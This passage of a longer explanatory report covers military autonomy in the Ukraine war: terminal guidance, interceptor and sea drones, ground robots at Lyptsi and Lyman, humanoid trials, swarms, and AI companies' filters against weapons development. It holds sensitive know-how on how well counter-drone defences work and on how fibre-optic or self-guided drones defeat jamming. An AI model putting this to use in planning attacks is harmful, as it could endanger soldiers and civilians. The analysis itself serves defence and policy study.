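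Military manufacturers could go further by requiring an authorisation code before a guidance module works, or by making it stop working after a few months unless the army renews it. A captured module would then lose its value, even if its captors could otherwise have used it without breaking the encryption. But a late renewal could lock a Ukrainian crew's own drones while the crew was under fire, so soldiers would have good reason to resist the idea.

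AI companies can refuse requests, watch for suspicious work and ban users. Anthropic has added automated filters for weapons development, but it expects them to make mistakes because civilian engineers write very similar code. Its Russian drone case shows the difficulty, since eight of the nine accounts linked to the team did only ordinary freelance work.

A company cannot ban someone who runs its model on their own computer. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to build in any safeguards before release, and users may later remove them. Governments could ask developers to test models for weapons skills before release, as Anthropic did. But a strict limit on releases would deprive many harmless users of a useful model, and the tests so far measure success in simulation rather than the harm a release would cause.

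Limits on sharing combat data have a clearer benefit. Companies train their software inside the Ukrainian ministry's own system, which keeps millions of labelled pictures out of circulation. The videos that both armies have already published remain available, but they lack the labels and consistent quality that make the ministry's collection valuable. Ukraine would lose much of this protection if it gave copies of the collection to many foreign partners with weaker security.

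### Defending the likely targets

Defending likely targets works even if a group already has the drones. In Lyammouri's record, 69 per cent of incidents were attacks on fixed sites such as bases and militia camps. Lyammouri also simulated attacks on military bases, mines, pipelines and urban sites with different levels of protection. In these simulations, an integrated system of detection, jamming and interceptors cut expected losses by 48 to 89 per cent. The largest uncertainty in the model was how often a group would attack a given site.

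The integrated system stopped about 90 per cent of ordinary drones in the simulation but only 51 per cent of those on fibre-optic cable. If it stops each drone with probability *s* and a group sends *n* drones, the chance that at least one gets through is:

*P(at least one gets through) = 1 − sⁿ*

For two drones, this is 19 per cent if they are ordinary and 74 per cent if they use cable. The formula assumes that each drone's chance is independent and that the defenders don't run out of interceptors, but they would run out against an attack as large as the one at Gao.

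Lyammouri didn't simulate drones with terminal guidance. Defenders might detect these drones' radio links early in the flight, but jamming near the target wouldn't stop them. Relying on jammers to protect sites could therefore push armed groups towards cable-controlled drones and terminal guidance software, as jamming did in Ukraine. Governments that buy jammers should also plan for nets, guns and interceptor drones, which can stop a drone however it is guided.

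Some useful measures are cheap. Giving soldiers smoke grenades and training them in their use cut expected casualties by 17 to 25 per cent in the simulation, even at sites with no other equipment. Smoke should also help against terminal guidance. Bases can also raise readiness before April, because 32 per cent of recorded attacks took place between April and June.

Counter-drone equipment does little against a combined drone and ground attack. In simulations of such attacks, portable systems raised the share of drones stopped from 10 to 29 per cent, but casualties hardly fell because the ground fighters kept attacking. Remote posts still need guards, walls and rapid air support, because a jammer alone won't make them safe.

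## Which robots and skills mature first

Most of the robots that armed groups have copied are aircraft, and autonomy in Ukraine has also advanced furthest in the air. Ukraine also runs thousands of ground vehicles and has sunk warships with unmanned boats, but people steer nearly all of these machines. Wide use is therefore weak evidence that a robot's software is dependable, meaning that the robot succeeds at a known rate in known conditions without a person's help. Armies publish far more about how many robots they use than about how often those robots fail.

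Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The figure comes from the points scheme, which logs successful missions but not robots that got stuck or hit a mine, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Even a success rate would mostly measure how well the remote drivers and their communication links performed.

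| Machine | Ukrainian numbers | Autonomous functions in use in 2026 | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike drones | Millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year | Terminal guidance, visual navigation, target recognition | Preparing the warhead, launching, and usually choosing the target |
| Interceptor drones | A government target of 1,000 a day, set in 2025 | Terminal guidance and, according to developers, some automatic attacks | Deciding which drone to chase and usually flying close to it |
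| Sea drones | No public total | Following a route, some help with recognising targets | Steering the attack |
| Ground vehicles | Several thousand | Very few | Driving, shooting and loading |
| Humanoids | Two in trials | Balance and a few practised movements | Supervising nearly every task |

### Strike drones

Terminal guidance on strike drones has the best evidence of reliability. Six of seven manufacturers passed the Ukrainian defence ministry's test of it in September 2026, though each had only three attempts. Ukraine also uses it widely. According to Axe, the country produces millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, although not all of them carry the software.

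Other skills on the same aircraft are less mature. Visual navigation is still unreliable over snow and water, as is target recognition on busy roads. No drone is known to judge whether an attack would be lawful.

### Interceptor drones

In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Ukrainian manufacturers for at least 1,000 interceptor drones a day. Interceptors are one layer of a defence that also includes ground and airborne radars, other sensors, software and fighter aircraft, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. Typically, radar finds the attacking drone, a pilot flies an interceptor towards it, and software may take over for the last part of the flight.

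The sky suits this software because it contains few obstacles and few civilian objects, but the time available can be very short. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 kilometres an hour and locks on from 500 metres. If it chases a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour, it closes the distance in 15 seconds. It can't catch a jet-powered drone flying at 450 kilometres an hour from behind, so it has to approach head-on. The two then close at 750 kilometres an hour and cover the 500 metres in 2.4 seconds. A video delay of half a second would take up 3 per cent of the chase and 21 per cent of the head-on approach. Interceptors would therefore benefit from autonomy even if nobody jammed them.

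Russia has been sending more of these jets, and Ukraine has become better at stopping them. About a third evaded interception in October 2026, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of them and neutralised 91 per cent of Russia's other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). That left 255 jets and about 70 other drones, so Russia must have launched roughly 1,100 jets and 780 other drones.

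On 6 December the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, and called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). An 80 per cent success rate would be excellent for a strike drone, but an air defence with that rate still lets hundreds of warheads through.

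These are national rates for all defences, so they don't show how well interceptor drones perform, let alone their software. Guns and missiles also contribute, and Katola reports one brigade's claim that its ground robot shot down a jet on 23 November. The defence also depends on Starlink, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that outages threatened the progress against jets.

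### Sea drones

Ukraine's sea drones have succeeded in combat with little autonomy. In February and March 2024, Magura V5 boats operated by Ukraine's military intelligence agency sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship. The agency says that later Maguras armed with missiles shot down a helicopter in December 2024 and two fighter jets in May 2025. Remote operators steered the attacks while watching video from the boats over a satellite link.

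In October 2025 Ukraine's security service presented a new version of its Sea Baby drone boat, with a range of more than 1,500 kilometres. The Associated Press reported that the boat had AI-assisted targeting to distinguish friend from foe. This software helps an operator recognise targets, and the report didn't establish that a boat had chosen and attacked a ship by itself.

The open sea has no trees or ditches, but a boat's camera sits close to the water, where waves shake it and hide the target. The horizon is about 3.6 kilometres away from a camera 1 metre above the water, and about 36 kilometres away from a drone at 100 metres. Developers also have far fewer recordings of attacks on ships than of attacks on trucks.

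A Magura sea drone reportedly costs about $250,000, as much as 500 cheap FPV drones, and many ships in the Black Sea are civilian. Its operators therefore have good reasons to supervise each attack to the end, as long as the satellite link holds.

### Ground vehicles

A ground robot has to deal with mud, craters, wire, ditches and debris, and each one can end the trip. If it has a probability *r* of crossing each stretch of ground without help, its chance of completing *n* stretches alone is:

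*P(no help needed) = rⁿ*

A ground robot with a 99 per cent chance of crossing each 100 metres without help completes a 5-kilometre trip unaided only about 60 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance on each stretch, which means a tenth as many failures. An aircraft meets few obstacles until it descends.

CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to explore autonomous ground navigation. In September 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reported that even the latest machine vision had trouble with the churned-up land between the armies. Remote driving became more practical as Ukrainian units got more Starlink terminals, which are harder to jam than ordinary radio. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Ukraine was probably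 working hard on autonomous ground robots and would probably "crack the problem at scale".

Ground robots mostly carry supplies. Trucks can no longer drive safely near the front, and *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that some robots carry loads of 200 to 300 kilograms under fire. Robot use rose every month from January to August, when they completed 25,143 supply and evacuation missions. *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the number of units with ground robots grew from 117 to 230 in the first months of the year. The ministry had approved 50 new models by September, compared with 60 in all of 2025.

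### From Lyptsi to Lyman

The attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 was an early test of ground robots in an assault. According to CSIS, some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns. The force destroyed Russian positions, and the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS doesn't describe any robot staying to hold the ground.

Ukrainian units have since tried other uses. North of Dobropillya, operators used three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. In July 2026 Ukrainian units dropped a robot with a machine gun onto the Kinburn Spit, an occupied strip of land on the Black Sea, but the result was unclear, according to Noone. In September the Third Army Corps said that bomber drones had carried explosive ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, The Moscow Times'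 Russian service reported.

The largest reported assault took place near Lyman in November 2026. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays the Russian account that Ukraine sent 28 vehicles: two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with anti-tank weapons and eight carrying explosives to detonate at the target. The Russian sources said their forces repelled the attack. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) also concludes that the Russian drones won, although Axe expects Ukraine to try again because it is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

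The assault at Lyptsi involved no infantry and took place almost two years before the one at Lyman, which 24 Kanal called the first in history carried out only by robots. Operators controlled the vehicles remotely in both assaults.

Reuters visited a robot unit of the Third Army Corps, whose operators sat at screens with controllers in their hands. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, the Reuters report as reprinted by The Jerusalem Post, says the corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026. At least two Russian soldiers had surrendered to the unit's robots. But the robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a trench or a building as infantry can.

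Ground robots are also easy targets. Ukraine's drone forces had hit more than 3,000 Russian ones in 2026 by mid-September, including over 500 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). The number had passed 4,000 by late November. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's total since 2022 is only 3,213, which may exclude damaged vehicles and repeat hits.

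### The Army of Robots

On 26 September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, launched the "Army of Robots", a network of private companies, at a technology conference in Lviv. The network is linked to a firm he is founding with support from Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports two deadlines. A humanoid robot is to strike its first Russian soldier within six months of the launch, and robots and drones working together under shared algorithms are to take a Russian position without infantry within a year.

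The first deadline is a weak test of the technology. A humanoid that fires one shot under remote control would meet it, though a gun on wheels could do the same for less money. The second goal would be more useful militarily but is much harder. At Lyptsi the robots destroyed positions and withdrew, while at Lyman they never got through. To take a trench, robots would have to find any soldiers still inside and keep working after some of the robots were lost.

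### Humanoids

Fedorov wants humanoids to start with jobs such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor. Two legs and hands might help in trenches and buildings built for people. Noone reports that the Ukrainian army considers humanoids heavy, expensive and prone to falling over, and Tollast expects four-legged robots to reach the front sooner. Amir (2026) argues in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* that cost and technical limits favour simpler, wheeled machines.

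No combat trial of a humanoid robot had been confirmed by early December 2026. The closest was a test of two Phantom MK-1 robots that the American start-up Foundation Future Industries sent to Ukraine for non-combat supply and reconnaissance work. According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), the robots had short battery life, couldn't carry heavy loads, and were poorly protected against water and dust. The trials also showed that a robot in the field needs stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall.

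The company says its next model, the MK2, can carry 91 kilograms, less than half the load of some tracked robots. It plans early production for the start of 2027, but it ran short of cash in late October and paid staff late. In July it had said humanoids might become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). It supports military use only if a person makes the final decision to use force.

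Teaching such a robot to use its hands is harder than teaching a drone to follow a truck. The company says its software can learn one task from as few as 60 demonstrations, but Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) explains that training the underlying models takes very large amounts of video, simulation and other spatial data. Each new task also adds ways to fail. If reloading a machine gun takes ten movements and the robot gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the job only about 60 per cent of the time, unless it can detect and correct its mistakes.

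### What a swarm requires

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves. A thousand drones in a light show aren't a swarm if each follows a path that a central computer planned in advance.

The advantage of a swarm is easiest to see when drones choose targets. If ten drones each pick one of ten trucks at random, without communicating, the chance that none picks a particular truck is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. On average they attack only six or seven trucks, and some trucks get two or three drones. A swarm could send one drone to each truck, but the drones would have to agree on which truck is which, even when they see the trucks from different sides. They would also have to avoid one another and reassign targets when a drone is lost.

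They need working links for this, which jammers may disrupt. Drones close to one another can communicate more easily than they can with a distant pilot, but the number of possible connections grows quickly:

*connections = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2*

Three drones have 3 possible connections between them, 25 have 300 and 100 have 4,950. Engineers limit the number in use by having each drone communicate only with its neighbours, but information about a lost drone or a new target then takes longer to reach the whole group.

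Researchers have demonstrated parts of this for years. In 2016 the US military released 103 small Perdix drones from fighter jets, and they flew in formation over a test range. *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (Zhou et al., 2022) describes ten palm-sized drones that crossed a bamboo forest using only their own sensors and computers. Neither swarm had to find and attack targets while an enemy jammed it.

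Combat use has involved much smaller groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones and at most with eight, although the company had tested it with 25. Typically, one drone scouted while the other two carried bombs, and the software let them decide when to strike and in what order. This coordination is a limited form of swarming. Earlier in 2025, CSIS had found only small-scale experiments and no swarm that could make decisions and adapt as a group.

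### Testing an explanation

Strike drones may have matured first because they operate in fairly open surroundings, their users tolerate failures, the drones are expendable, developers have plenty of data, and the link to the operator is unreliable. If this explanation is right, robots that meet more of these five conditions should be more autonomous.

| Machine | Open surroundings | Failure tolerated | Expendable | Plentiful data | Unreliable link | Autonomy in 2026 |
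|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV strike drones | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High in the final approach |
| Interceptor drones | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Growing |
| Sea drones | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Low |
| Ground vehicles | No | Partly | Partly | Growing | Yes | Low |
| Humanoids | No | No | No | No | Yes | Very low |
| Robotaxis | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Very high |

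The explanation fits strike drones and humanoids well. It also accounts for ground vehicles, which strongly need autonomy but face much harder terrain. More than 100,000 missions have surely produced a lot of video, but the video mainly shows how people drive, and each shell can change the road before the next trip.

Interceptors fit the five conditions less well. Their crews usually work over friendly territory, so jamming matters less than it does for an FPV pilot. Much of their need for software comes from speed, which is not one of the conditions. Sea drones show that a robot in open surroundings can still have little autonomy if its satellite link holds and each attack is valuable enough to supervise.

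Robotaxis are the clearest counterexample to the explanation. They are expensive, work among pedestrians and must almost never cause serious harm, yet they complete whole trips without a driver. The five conditions may help predict where an army will first find imperfect autonomy useful, but they don't predict where autonomy will become most dependable.

Even the cases that fit well are weak evidence, because the conditions tend to occur together. An army can afford to lose cheap drones, so it flies more of them and collects more data. With five kinds of military robot and five conditions, nobody can tell which condition matters most. Fibre-optic drones are a useful check because they resemble other FPV drones except for the link. When cable made the link reliable, many Ukrainian crews chose cable over autonomy software, which suggests that losing the link was a major reason for wanting autonomy.

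### Civilian work came first

Another view is that civilian engineers develop most of these skills and armies adapt them. Skydio's first drone, the R1 of 2018, for example, used a commercial Nvidia computer to follow cyclists, runners and skiers while avoiding trees. The company turned to police and military customers later. In 2016, DJI had already introduced a function that kept a chosen person in view, nine years before AI targeting came into wide use on Ukrainian FPV drones.

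Drone racing has advanced fast autonomous flight. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift mainly in simulation, where its software learned by trial and error to fly through gates quickly. Using its own camera and motion sensors, Swift then won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. Eight of its ten defeats involved a collision. Swift knew the course in advance and flew through stationary gates, whereas targets in combat can hide, move or shoot back.

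In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It used one forward-facing camera and an Nvidia Orin computer, from the same family of modules that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones. At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone. Software has reached champion level on a prepared course but does not reliably beat the best people. None of these skills needed combat data.

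This view explains where the technology came from better than the five conditions do, but it is worse at explaining why terminal guidance spread so quickly on cheap weapons after 2024, even though the basic tracking methods were already old. Jamming created the demand, and fighting supplied pictures of camouflaged vehicles, which sports drones would not have filmed. Civilian engineers mostly invented the skills, but the war determined which ones armies bought and how cheaply companies had to make them.

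### Robotaxis and rare mistakes

Waymo's driverless taxis show how much more a civilian robot may have to achieve than a military one. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but no military robot has a public safety record nearly that large.

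Even so, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept driving in cities. The company said nobody was hurt. Cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail in unusual situations such as construction closures, because these closures make up a tiny share of all driving.

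Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If its software made a serious mistake on one ride in 10,000, it would make more than 50 a week. By contrast, a strike drone that missed three times in ten would be among the best at the front. Waymo could also stop offering one type of trip while its engineers looked for the cause, whereas an army under attack can rarely withdraw a weapon for a fault that harms people it never sees.

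### Skills that transfer to civilian robots

Finding a position without satellites should transfer well to civilian drones. Inspection drones need it in tunnels and under bridges, and rescue drones need it wherever signals fail. Tracking through smoke or darkness could help firefighters, although developers would need to train the software on pictures of people in distress instead of army trucks. Small models that run on cheap chips would also suit farm machines and delivery drones.

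Manufacturers can learn from thousands of supply trips how to keep mud out of motors or recover from a lost link, which is also useful in mining and disaster relief, even if a person still drives. An ambulance service could use the same vehicles to reach a casualty, but evacuation robots mostly depend on someone to put the patient on board.

Developing attack drones helps much less with robots' behaviour around people. A home or delivery robot has to notice a child, give way and stop safely when it is unsure. Software that keeps a drone heading for its target after the link fails does not help a robot decide when to stop.

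Combat robots help least with learning to handle objects. A strike drone touches its target once and destroys itself, so it produces no examples of how hard to grip a cup or what to do when a door sticks. Ground robots mostly carry things that soldiers load and unload. Reloading a gun or changing a battery would produce more useful data, but only if robots do it often enough, and engineers can collect this kind of data more cheaply and safely in a factory or warehouse.
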